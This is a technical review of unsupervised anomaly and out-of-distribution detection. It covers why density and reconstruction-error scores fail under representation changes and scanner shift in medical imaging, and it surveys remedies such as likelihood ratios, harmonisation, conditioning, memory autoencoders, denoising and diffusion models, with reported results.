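Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A brightness of 0.2 has density 0.4 and a brightness of 0.8 has density 1.6, so the darker value looks more anomalous. If the image stores y = x⁴ instead, the density becomes 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is 12.5 for the darker value and 0.78 for the brighter one, so the brighter value now looks more anomalous. Storing x² would make every brightness equally dense. Cameras routinely apply similar curves before anyone sees the image.

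Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing how the data is represented can alter its density almost without limit. For any strictly positive density and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a representation in which the density equals that score. In two or more dimensions, a change of representation can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests fail in the same way because they also rely on the density.

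They also give an example with ordinary pixel colours, in which most of an image's pixels are dark and about one in a thousand is white. A viewer would pick out the white pixels at once. But the dark pixels spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white pixels' range, so the two groups have the same density, and a density threshold flags only a particular dark grey.

Zhang and colleagues answer that a density of zero stays zero under any such conversion, so anomalies that could never occur among normal images remain detectable. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even slight Gaussian noise gives every image a nonzero density. Zhang and colleagues' argument is especially weak for medical images, since a faint lesion can look very much like something a healthy scan might contain.

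In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to reach a similar conclusion. The chance that an image is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine the numerator. In their example, normal and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true normal density gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it also flags low values, which are nearly always normal. An incorrect model centred far below zero gives 0.921, because it ranks higher values as more anomalous. In their experiments with real images, making a model of image features fit the normal data less well also steadily improved its detection, and a modern diffusion transformer failed badly when they used its training loss as the score.

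### Corrections and their limits

Many corrections replace the density with a ratio of two densities. Changing the representation rescales both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio doesn't change. But the user must then choose a second distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed training the second model on randomly corrupted copies of the normal images, so that it would learn only background statistics. The kind of corruption makes a large difference. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports tests of such ratios with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. At SVHN's original brightness, the AUROC was 0.947 with blurred copies and 0.050 with random corruption. Brightness also affected the results with blurred copies, where the AUROC rose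 to 0.995 for the darkest SVHN images and fell to 0.312 for the brightest.

Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor as the second model. Their score is the number of bits the trained model uses to encode the image minus the number the compressor uses, so an image no longer looks in-distribution just because it is simple. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

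| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | With complexity correction |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |

The correction helps most when the datasets differ most in complexity. It helped much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain other photographs of everyday things. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the AUROC for TinyImageNet fell from 0.642 to 0.589. A small lesion would barely change the compressed size of a scan, so there is little reason to expect this correction to reveal it. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, and proposes a similar ratio for them.

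Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed in 2020, is specific to VAEs. It keeps the decoder fixed, optimises the distribution of codes for the image under test, and measures how much the bound improves. The improvement should be small for familiar images, because the encoder already does nearly as well as possible on them, and larger for others. The method requires a separate optimisation for every image, and it fails if the encoder generalises too well. In the two-pixel example, a linear encoder can give the best possible code distribution for every image, normal or not, in which case the regret is always zero.

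Hierarchical VAEs have several layers of codes, and the lower layers encode fine detail. Maaløe and colleagues scored images after replacing the encoder's output for the lower layers with the prior, so that detail shared by most images could no longer produce a high likelihood. Zhang and colleagues note that detection improved while the approximate likelihoods got worse. But a hairline crack or a small lesion is also fine detail, and its effect could easily be hidden by the errors that this replacement adds across the image.

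Zhang and colleagues prove that for essentially any score that reduces an image to one number, some unfamiliar distribution exists on which it does no better than chance, so no further refinement can produce a score that works on every distribution. For instance, if normal points form a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, each point can be moved along a circle around the cloud's centre until all the points lie on a single diagonal line. The line looks nothing like the cloud, but each point is still the same distance from the centre, so its density under the original Gaussian is unchanged.

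### An autoencoder that detects anomalies in only one direction

*Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually clear example of complexity bias in a plain autoencoder. Its images show jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from simulated proton collisions. Each image is 40 by 40 pixels, and a pixel's brightness is the share of the jet's momentum that arrives there. Ordinary jets, called QCD jets, come from light quarks or gluons and have most of their brightness near the centre. Jets from decaying top quarks tend to have three prongs.

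The network compressed each image into 32 values. When the researchers trained it on 100,000 ordinary jets, it detected top jets as anomalies with an AUROC of 0.912. They then trained the same design on top jets and tested whether it would flag ordinary ones. The AUROC was 0.365, worse than guessing. Training on top jets did improve the network's reconstruction of them, but ordinary jets still usually had the lower error.

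Reconstruction error does not measure probability mainly because the images are sparse. Most pixels are zero and a few are very bright, so the squared error depends almost entirely on those few. In one top jet tracked through training, the network had learned the four brightest pixels well after about 100 epochs but still failed to reproduce most of the dimmer ones. Suppose a network reproduces the four brightest pixels of any jet and outputs zero elsewhere. An ordinary jet might have 3% of its brightness outside those four, spread evenly across 10 pixels, for a summed squared error of 10 × 0.003² = 0.00009. A top jet with 40% spread evenly across 20 other pixels has an error of 20 × 0.02² = 0.008, about 90 times as much. The network would flag the top jet whether it had trained on ordinary jets or top jets.

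Real top jets have more non-zero pixels on average, and the reconstruction error rose with the number of non-zero pixels. Ordinary jets were also easier to reconstruct than top jets with the same number of non-zero pixels, presumably because a three-pronged pattern is harder to encode. The network's success at detecting top jets after training on ordinary ones is therefore weak evidence that it had learned what an ordinary jet looks like. Finke and colleagues recommend swapping the normal and anomalous classes as a routine check.

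They then tried to make the network attend to dim pixels by changing the brightness scale before training. All of these changes except the last are invertible.

| Brightness scale | AUROC, top jets as anomalies | AUROC, ordinary jets as anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.912 | 0.365 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 |
| Logarithmic | 0.840 | 0.662 |
| Every non-zero pixel equal | 0.404 | 0.704 |

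Reconstruction error, like density, depends on how pixel values are represented. Taking the fourth root of each pixel loses no information, yet it turned a detector that worked in one direction into one that worked moderately well in both. A second remedy blurs the image and its reconstruction before comparing them, so that slightly misplaced pixels add less error. On the original pixel scale, it raised the AUROC in the reverse direction only to 0.486.

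Rescaling brightened the dim pixels, which made images with few non-zero pixels harder for the top-trained network to reconstruct. This reversed the old bias in favour of ordinary jets, so the improvement owes little to the network modelling top jets better. None of the networks trained on rescaled images with ordinary squared error detected ordinary jets better than a rule that flags the images with the fewest non-zero pixels.

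## Telling an anomaly from a change of scanner

The method also works only if nothing but an anomaly raises the reconstruction error. A new scanner can raise it too, even when the model reconstructs familiar healthy scans closely and removes every lesion. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compares scans with similar amounts of damaged tissue and reports that even the best algorithms outlined larger lesions markedly less accurately when the scanner was unfamiliar.

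### Four kinds of image

A scan may be healthy or diseased, and it may come from a familiar scanner or a new one. Suppose a brain covers 100 pixels and the model makes an error of 0.005 at each of them on a familiar healthy scan. A lesion adds 0.5 at four pixels, and a new scanner adds 0.02 at all of them. If the errors simply add up, the mean absolute errors are:

| | Familiar scanner | New scanner |
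|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Diseased | 0.025 | 0.045 |

A healthy scan from the new scanner has the same score as a diseased scan from the familiar one. A threshold of 0.015 works perfectly on the familiar scanner but flags every patient on the new one, while a threshold of 0.035 works on the new scanner but misses every lesion on the familiar one. The score depends on both the size of the lesion and the size of the shift between scanners, and a single number is not enough to recover both.

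A residual map contains more information than its mean, but sometimes even the whole image isn't enough to tell an anomaly from a change of scanner. In the two-pixel example, the camera that brightens the right-hand pixel turns the healthy image (0.2, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.5). A lesion seen through the old camera can produce the same image.

Brain scans pose the same problem. *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI* (Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Normal ageing often enlarges them, but enlargement in a young patient may indicate disease. Whether the image is anomalous depends on the patient's age, which is not part of the image.

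### Healthy volunteers and tumour patients

Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, measured how badly a VAE confuses an anomaly with a change of scanner. They trained it on T2 slices from 653 healthy people in CamCAN, a Cambridge study of ageing, and tested it on T2 slices from BraTS 2017, which contains scans of tumour patients made with other scanners and settings. They used BraTS slices without a tumour as healthy but shifted images. They knew of no public dataset with both healthy and diseased brains, so they made diseased images without a shift by adding bright blobs to CamCAN slices.

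The researchers first tested whether each score could separate BraTS slices from CamCAN slices. They then tested whether it could separate BraTS slices with a tumour from healthy slices, which came from both datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | Healthy BraTS against CamCAN | Tumour BraTS against CamCAN | Tumour against all healthy slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
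| KL term | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Full VAE objective | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| WAIC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| DoSE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

WAIC averages an image's log-likelihood across several VAEs and subtracts the variance, so an image is scored as more unfamiliar if its average log-likelihood is low or the values vary widely between models. DoSE estimates how common an image's error, KL term and objective value are among the training images. For the last column, DoSE also used the entropy of the residual map.

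Reconstruction error was better at detecting a change of dataset in healthy slices (AUROC 0.84) than at detecting tumours (0.72). Even 0.72 overstates tumour detection, because some of the healthy slices came from CamCAN and were easy to tell from BraTS tumours (0.92). An AUROC is an average over pairs of tumour and healthy slices, so one can estimate the effect. If a quarter of the healthy slices came from CamCAN, the AUROC against BraTS's own healthy slices would be about 0.65, since 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 0.72. If half did, it would be 0.52.

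The figure of 0.84 also reflects more than the scanner's effect. A tumour can displace tissue in neighbouring slices that contain no tumour, and tumour-free slices are more often near the top and bottom of the head. For comparison, the error separated artificial lesions from healthy slices with an AUROC of 0.83 when there was no shift, though these lesions were bright blobs, which may be easier to find than real tumours.

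Heer and colleagues recommend WAIC as a first filter because it detected BraTS slices best, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.87 for plain error across slices with and without tumours. On healthy slices alone, the two scores tied at 0.84, so WAIC's lead came from the slices with tumours.

WAIC also gave 0.68 for the untouched slices in the artificial-lesion set, while plain error gave 0.51. These slices come from CamCAN and should give about 0.5. Perhaps scores varied less between the VAEs on slices they had trained on than on new ones from the same study.

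The KL term failed more obviously. It scored handwritten digits and random noise as more normal than nearly every brain slice, with AUROCs of 0.00.

Heer and colleagues then tried histogram matching, which adjusts each scan's brightness values to match those of one reference person's scan. The AUROC for tumours rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, and the Dice score for outlining them from 0.31 to 0.34. The shift remained, since healthy BraTS slices were as easy to tell from CamCAN slices as before (0.85 against 0.84).

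Mirroring the matched images left to right hardly affected detection, as expected, because the brain is nearly symmetrical. Turning them upside down cut the AUROC for tumours from 0.74 to 0.59. The model was not trained on inverted brains, and its errors on the misplaced anatomy probably hid those on the tumours.

### Concentrated and spread-out errors

A tumour should leave large errors in a small area, while a new scanner should leave smaller errors across the brain. Heer and colleagues tried to exploit this difference by measuring the entropy of the residual map. They divided the residuals by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and calculated

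H = −(1/log n) · Σⱼ rⱼ log rⱼ,

where n is the number of pixels in the brain and rⱼ is pixel j's share of the error. H is 1 if the error is the same everywhere and 0 if it all falls on one pixel.

In the 100-pixel example, both healthy scans have an entropy of 1. The diseased scans have an entropy of 0.54 on the familiar scanner and 0.82 on the new one, so a threshold of 0.9 sorts all four scans correctly, which a threshold on mean error could not do. The new scanner still weakens the signal, because the errors it adds dilute the error from the lesion.

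This success depends on the new scanner adding the same error everywhere. If it instead changes the sharpness of edges, the errors concentrate there. If the same total error falls on ten edge pixels, at 0.2 each, the entropy of the healthy scan drops to 0.69, below that of the diseased scan from the new scanner. The assumption also fails for disease that affects the whole brain and for local artefacts, such as the loss of signal around a metal implant.

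In the experiment, entropy separated tumour slices from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.72 of plain error. It reached only 0.71 on the artificial lesions, where there was no shift. Behrendt and colleagues describe the distinction between global and local errors as promising, and call for tests that vary the scanner and the disease separately. The results so far give little support for using entropy to make that distinction.

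### Rejecting unfamiliar scans first

A hospital could put a separate check, or gate, in front of the lesion detector to let through only scans the detector can handle. A gate built from healthy scans alone has the same problem as the detector. If WAIC were the gate, it would reject tumour slices first, because they scored as even less familiar than healthy slices from the new scanners.

Researchers also disagree about what a gate should reject. They use "covariate shift" for a change in imaging conditions or population and "semantic shift" for a new category, such as a disease absent from training. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible. A gate that ignored all covariate shifts would therefore accept a scan ruined by movement, which needs repeating even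 if the patient is healthy.

Gates are most convincing where the user doesn't need to know why a scan is unusual. Software that plans radiotherapy from MRI can go wrong on almost any unusual scan, so a gate only needs to send such scans to a person. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built from 384 pelvic scans made on one scanner. The model turns each scan into a grid of discrete codes, hides some of them and predicts them from the rest. It flags areas where the actual codes are improbable or where the restored image differs from the original.

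The gate's AUROC was 0.97 for simulated artefacts and 0.95 for 36 real anomalies. In 24 of those 36 cases, the acquisition also differed, for example in its field of view or another MRI setting. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the gate detects unusual anatomy alone. The gate missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer (a gel that separates the prostate from the rectum), whose scans followed the usual protocol. Kadhim and colleagues found no universal threshold and say that each site, scanner and task needs its own calibration.

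Training a gate on examples of what it should reject can make it perform better. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes one that examines the regions where a program has marked a tumour. After training with outlier scans, it had an AUROC above 0.90 on the harder sets of unfamiliar scans and an almost perfect one on the easier sets.

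Unlabelled images from daily use can also help. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila argue in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the unfamiliar images a detector meets depend on where it is used, so it should adapt to them. Their detector started from 4,261 healthy chest X-rays and then received ten batches of 50 images, a fifth of them diseased. Its AUROC averaged 0.909 over this period, against 0.853 for a standard detector that used only the healthy images.

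However, the detector labels each new batch using its own earlier scores. If a hospital replaced its scanner, the detector could easily add healthy scans from the new machine to the list of images to reject, along with the diseased ones. Someone would have to notice and correct the labels.

Gates may also miss small shifts. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that standard anomaly detectors struggled to detect slight changes in the input distribution. A scan could therefore pass the gate with enough extra error to hide a faint lesion.

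### Making the scans alike

Harmonisation alters a scan to look as though it came from a familiar scanner. The differences it has to remove can be large. *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style* (2026) examines volunteers who were scanned at every site. Before harmonisation, an image network's features grouped the scans by site, even though the people were the same. Afterwards, the groups largely overlapped.

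Harmonisation can also obscure signs of disease. Suppose 90% of a healthy reference brain is tissue with a brightness of 0.4 and 10% is fluid with a brightness of 0.8. A patient on the same scanner has 80% tissue, 10% fluid and a lesion with a brightness of 0.9 in the remaining 10%. Histogram matching gives the brightest tenth of the patient's brain the value 0.8 and everything else 0.4. The lesion now has the brightness of healthy fluid and the fluid has the brightness of tissue, so the model may flag the fluid.

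A better method would identify which differences come from the scanner. To do this, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, used the technical record stored with each scan, which lists the scanner model, field strength and timing settings. Their data were 169,634 brain scans from 40,005 patients in London. They trained one network to give similar codes to scans with similar settings, regardless of the patient. They trained a second network on pairs of different scans from the same session to separate a scan into a map of the anatomy and a code for its contrast. The second network harmonises a scan by keeping the anatomy map and replacing the contrast code.

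In ten volunteers scanned at several sites, harmonisation reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the site from 0.79 to 0.42. The average error in predicting a person's age from the scan barely changed (8.80 years before and 8.89 after), so harmonisation seems to have preserved the age-related anatomy.

Avci and colleagues also trained a lesion segmentation network at each of three hospitals in turn and applied it at the other two. Harmonising the new hospital's scans with their method generally maintained or improved the network's accuracy, while two earlier harmonisation methods made it much worse in several cases.

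This is the best recent case for harmonisation, but the segmentation network had learned from outlined lesions, and a reconstruction detector might respond differently to slight changes that harmonisation leaves behind. Avci and colleagues warn that their method only partly separates disease from the other factors and might treat disease as scanner style. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that current techniques can remove site differences but that researchers still need to verify that biological information survives.

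*IHF-Harmony* (2026) uses invertible transformations to preserve fine structures that other methods lose. Invertibility ensures that the result still contains the lesion's information, but the lesion may no longer stand out, because even an invertible change of brightness can greatly alter reconstruction error, as it did for the jet images.

### Training on more scanners

If the training set includes healthy scans from many scanners, the model can learn to reconstruct all of them. This reduces false alarms, but the model may miss some lesions because they resemble the normal variation between scanners. For example, suppose the two-pixel image (0.2, 0.5) is healthy on a new camera but shows a lesion on the old one. A model trained on healthy images from both cameras learns to treat (0.2, 0.5) as normal, so it misses the lesion on the old camera.

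The brain version of the gate by Kadhim and colleagues shows that training on mixed data can work. Its healthy scans came from three London hospitals and a second public collection, with different field strengths and protocols. To reduce the effect of scanner noise, the researchers compared the restored image with the model's ordinary reconstruction rather than with the scan. The AUROC was 0.81 over many kinds of abnormality. For each local abnormality, they chose the slice with the largest marked area, which probably raised the AUROC. They did not train a single-scanner model for comparison.

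A hospital can also adapt an existing model with its own healthy scans. In *CADD*, Lawry Aguila, Ijishakin and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 10,276 healthy people from the UK Biobank, then fine-tuned it on 269 scans from a Tokyo hospital. Someone must first confirm that the local scans are healthy, and do so again after each change of scanner. Avci and colleagues suggest filling gaps in training sets with synthetic scans for rare settings. Their generator can produce such scans, but it had to learn the effects of different settings from real scans.

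### Giving the model the patient's age or the scanner's settings

Adding the camera's identity to the model's input solves the two-camera problem. The model can then learn that normal images have equal pixels on the old camera and pixels that differ by 0.3 on the new one, so (0.2, 0.5) is anomalous only on the old camera. This is called conditioning, and the extra input can also be the patient's age.

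Lawry Aguila and colleagues tested conditioning on age and sex in their diffusion model and in a VAE. The table gives the AUROC for separating patients from healthy people. The UK Biobank patients had neurodegenerative and related disorders, the ADNI patients had memory problems or Alzheimer's disease, and the Tokyo patients had tumours or strokes.

| Test set | VAE | VAE with age and sex | Diffusion model | Diffusion model with age and sex |
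|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| ADNI | 0.580 | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.585 |
| Tokyo hospital | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.763 |

The only sizeable gain was for the diffusion model in Tokyo, where the test had just 32 healthy people and 58 patients. Even there, the plain VAE did better. Conditioning reduced the VAE's average error on healthy brains by 12% to 17% but hardly improved detection.

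The lower scores on ADNI may partly correct for the effect of age. Alzheimer's disease and ageing both change the brain, so a model that doesn't know a patient's age can score well by flagging old brains. Lawry Aguila and colleagues note that whether this is desirable depends on whether the user regards healthy ageing as an anomaly.

They left conditioning on scanner and site to future work. Such conditioning would require accurate records, which hospitals don't always have. Avci and colleagues built a check that compares each scan with its record. When they corrupted half the records, it detected the most severe errors with AUROCs of 0.976 or more, but subtle wrong or missing entries were harder to find. Even a correct record is of limited use for a scanner model absent from training, because the network hasn't learned how that scanner affects an image.

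### Listing harmless changes in advance

Engineers can also state which changes the detector should ignore. In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) did this for photographs of aero-engine blades. They altered the brightness, contrast, colour and shading of normal photographs and replaced their backgrounds, then recorded how a pretrained network's features changed. They removed the directions in which the features changed most from the anomaly score. This removal and their method of estimating the directions together raised the AUROC from 0.867 to 0.910.

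The final detector scored 0.956 on photographs with new backgrounds and 0.917 on those with new lighting. It scored lowest, at 0.860, on those with a new viewpoint, which was not on the list.

Defects also affected the features in some of the same directions as harmless changes. The listed directions contained about 42% of the squared feature error on both defective and normal patches, ten times the share expected by chance. Removing these directions therefore discards part of the evidence for a defect. Detection still worked because the errors on normal and defective patches shrank by similar proportions.

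Cao and colleagues located defects using an idea close to that of Heer and colleagues, that lighting tends to change the whole frame while a defect is local. They removed only directions that varied across whole images, and removed less when the errors were already concentrated. On the blades, this raised the pixel-level AUROC slightly, from 0.944 to 0.949.

A list of harmless changes is easier to write for a factory, where engineers know that a change of lamp does not damage a blade. If a hospital listed brightness as harmless, it could have fewer false alarms but also miss bright lesions.

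## Training methods that limit what the model can reconstruct

A list of harmless changes can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't help detect lesions that the network copies into its output. Researchers have tried to prevent this by restricting what the decoder receives, or by training the network on altered images and penalising it for reproducing the alterations.

### A memory of normal codes

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, placed a table of N learned codes between the encoder and the decoder. The decoder never receives the image's own code, only a mixture of stored ones:

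1. The encoder turns the image into a code z.
2. The model measures the cosine similarity between z and each stored code mᵢ, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(cos(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, mⱼ)).
3. It sets every weight that does not exceed a threshold, usually between 1/N and 3/N, to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
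4. The decoder receives the weighted average of the stored codes that remain.

Without the threshold in the third step, the decoder would receive a blend of every code in the table, even when one code matches z perfectly. If one of 100 stored codes matches z perfectly and the other 99 are perpendicular to it, the matching code gets a weight of only 0.027 and each of the others gets 0.0098. A threshold of 0.01 removes those 99.

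The network learns the stored codes along with its other parameters. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 0.0002 times the entropy of the mixing weights. The entropy penalty favours mixtures of few codes.

In the two-pixel example, if all the stored codes lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so does any weighted average of them. The model then reconstructs the overexposed image (1, 1) as no brighter than (0.6, 0.6), so the error is at least 0.16 instead of 0. But a mixture of codes from two groups of normal images can still fall in the gap between the groups, although the threshold makes this less likely.

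Memory-augmented autoencoders have done poorly on medical images. When Cai and colleagues added a memory to their plain autoencoder, the AUROC rose slightly on the RSNA chest X-rays, from 0.675 to 0.696, but fell on BraTS2021, from 0.826 to 0.639. They found that the codes of normal and diseased scans overlapped so much that a one-class classifier could not separate them. Replacing a diseased scan's code with stored normal codes achieves little when that code already looks normal.

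### Repairing damaged images

A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image x̃, made by adding noise to a normal image x, and has to output the clean one. The loss is

‖x − g(f(x̃))‖².

During training, copying the input leaves an error, because the input contains added noise that the target does not. After training, the network receives a scan without added noise, and the user hopes it will remove a lesion as if it were noise.

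Kascenas and colleagues proposed the best-known medical denoising autoencoder in 2022. Their network has skip connections, which carry fine detail from the encoder straight to the decoder. These would normally let lesions through too, but Cai and colleagues credit the denoising task with preventing much of this, so that the network keeps healthy detail and still removes disease. The added noise is coarse, made of blobs rather than single-pixel speckle.

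The blobs of noise used to train this denoising autoencoder suit large tumours better than small lesions. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection using Aggregated Normative Diffusion* (Frotscher, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model reached a Dice score of 0.763 on tumours but at most 0.126 on the multiple sclerosis lesions in another dataset, MSSEG. The scanners also differed, but the paper attributes the gap to the noise, which resembles large anomalies but not small ones.

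Inpainting hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in from the surroundings. Cai and colleagues tested a version that hid squares of 10 by 10 pixels during training and scored whole images afterwards. Its AUROC stayed within 0.006 of the plain autoencoder's on five datasets. This isn't surprising, since the lesion is part of the input during scoring and nothing forces the network to replace it. Hiding parts of the test image too would force the network to fill them in, but covering a scan this way takes many passes, and a lesion larger than the hidden square remains visible around it.

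### Synthetic anomalies

Noise is a crude imitation of disease, and one can try to make a better one. Foreign patch interpolation takes a second normal image x′ and blends a region of it into the first:

x̃ = (1 − a)x + a x′ inside the region, and x̃ = x elsewhere.

A network then learns to mark the altered pixels, but it may do so by learning to spot the joins. A later method hides the joins by blending brightness gradients instead of brightness. In tests by Cai and colleagues, this raised the AUROC on RSNA from 0.463 to 0.819.

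Realistic synthetic anomalies help mainly with detecting the disease they imitate. AnatPaste, which pastes patches inside the lungs, scored 0.884 on RSNA, compared with 0.682 for a similar method that pastes them anywhere. On retinal photographs with glaucoma, however, AnatPaste scored 0.718, lower than a plain autoencoder's 0.790.

These networks classify pixels without reconstructing the image. DRAEM (2021) combines pixel classification with reconstruction. One network repairs the synthetic anomaly, and a second compares the damaged image with the repaired one to produce the anomaly map. Cai and colleagues objected in 2023 that the second network can learn to recognise the artificial texture directly, without using the repaired image.

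### Searching for images that the model reconstructs too well

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon, Noh and Park needs no designed damage. During training it looks for images with a low reconstruction error and raises that error if they are not like the normal ones. Its loss includes the log Ω term, which penalises copying. Nobody can compute Ω for a realistic image, but its effect on the weights is easier to estimate. The gradient of log Ω equals minus the average gradient of the error over images drawn from the model's own distribution, exp(−error)/Ω. Training can therefore use the loss

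E₊ − E₋,

where E₊ is the average error on normal images and E₋ is the average error on images sampled from the model.

To sample, the algorithm starts from some image and repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − λ ∇error(xᵢ) + √(2λ) · noise.

The gradient moves the image towards lower error, and the noise keeps it from settling at one point. In the two-pixel example, a sample would move onto the diagonal, then randomly along it, and eventually reach (1, 1), where training would raise the error.

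*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, by the CMS Collaboration at CERN, shows how this can go wrong. The collaboration described each of 47,000 simulated jets from top-quark events by eight numbers and looked for jets containing hypothetical dark-matter particles. A plain autoencoder did no better than guessing, whether its code held two values or six. The normalised autoencoder did better at first, but its loss has no lower limit. Once E₊ could fall no further, training kept reducing the loss by raising E₋, and both errors diverged.

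Training became more stable when the loss was replaced with log cosh(E₊ − E₋), which is lowest when the average reconstruction error on normal images (E₊) equals that on samples drawn from the model (E₋). But after about 4,000 passes through the data, detection got worse while the loss stayed near zero. This can happen because two sets of images can have equal average errors and still look different. Suppose every normal image has brightness 0.5, while half the samples have brightness 0.5 and half have 0.9. If the network reconstructs all of them equally well, the loss is zero even though the network has failed to separate the images at 0.9 from normal ones.

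The Wasserstein distance does reflect this difference, because it measures the smallest average distance the samples would have to move to become the normal images, here 0.2. The CMS researchers used it as the training loss. Detection was then best when the distance was smallest, so users can decide when to stop training without any known anomalies. The method also worked with every hidden layer wider than the input, so it did not depend on a bottleneck.

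Computing the distance took about 90% of the training time, and training could be up to ten times slower than for the earlier normalised autoencoder. Scoring a new input takes no more computation than before. The distance is harder to estimate for images, because the error of an estimate from n samples in d dimensions shrinks only as n^(−1/d). Halving the error takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many samples when each input has eight numbers, and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as many when it has 4,096 pixels. The second figure is much too pessimistic for real scans, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but success with eight numbers is still weak evidence that the method would work on brain scans. For larger inputs, the researchers suggest an approximation that needs less computation and averages many one-dimensional distances.

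### Push and pull

Yamaç and colleagues return to designed damage but add an explicit penalty for copying it. They alter a normal image x to get x̃, pass x̃ through the network to get x̂, and add this to the ordinary reconstruction loss:

d(x̂, x) + max(0, α · d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃)).

Here d is a distance between images. The first term pulls the output towards the clean image. The second pushes the output away from the damaged image until the distance between them is at least α times the distance between the clean and damaged images. When α = 0, only the first term remains and the network is a denoising autoencoder.

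In the four-pixel example, a normal image may have a bright second or third pixel, but not both. Let x = (0, 1, 0, 0) and x̃ = (0, 1, 1, 0), and let d be straight-line distance, so the damage has size 1. A network that copies x̃ has a loss of 1 from the pull and α from the push. A network that returns x has zero loss if α is at most 1. In that range, the ideal output is the same as for denoising, and the push only increases the loss for copying.

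Larger values of α can give a correct repair and an excessive one the same loss. With α = 2, the loss is 1 for returning x and also for returning (0, 1, −1, 0), which overshoots the clean image by as much as the damage. Yamaç and colleagues show that margins above 1 can be met only if the training images themselves lie slightly off the ideal normal set, as noisy images do. In their experiments, performance levelled off at an α of 2 or 3.

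On CIFAR-10, with one kind of object treated as normal at a time, the loss gave an average AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.696 for the strongest earlier method in the comparison and 0.585 for the memory autoencoder. Yamaç and colleagues used validation images that included anomalies to choose among saved versions of the network, and many users would not have such images. On MNIST, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, the new loss raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Adding masking, a sparsity penalty and a second autoencoder trained on the codes raised it to 0.929.

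The gain was much larger for damaged photographs, where the average AUROC over seven blur tests rose from 0.568 to 0.889. Reconstructions of clean photographs were less accurate, with a mean squared error about 90 times that of the plain autoencoder, which had copied nearly everything. This did not harm detection, because the error on the most strongly blurred photographs was about 20 times the error on clean ones.

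### Diffusion models

Eleven of the 33 brain-imaging studies that Mahé and colleagues reviewed used diffusion models, more than used any other family. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of every strength. Training mixes a healthy scan x with random noise ε,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts ε, with the squared difference as its loss. To reconstruct a patient's scan, the user adds noise up to some intermediate step and lets the network remove it again, one step at a time. Whatever the noise has obliterated, the network replaces with healthy tissue, since it has seen nothing else.

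The chosen step must add enough noise to make the lesion unrecognisable, or the network will restore it. But too much noise also destroys the patient's own anatomy, and the network then returns a generic healthy brain.

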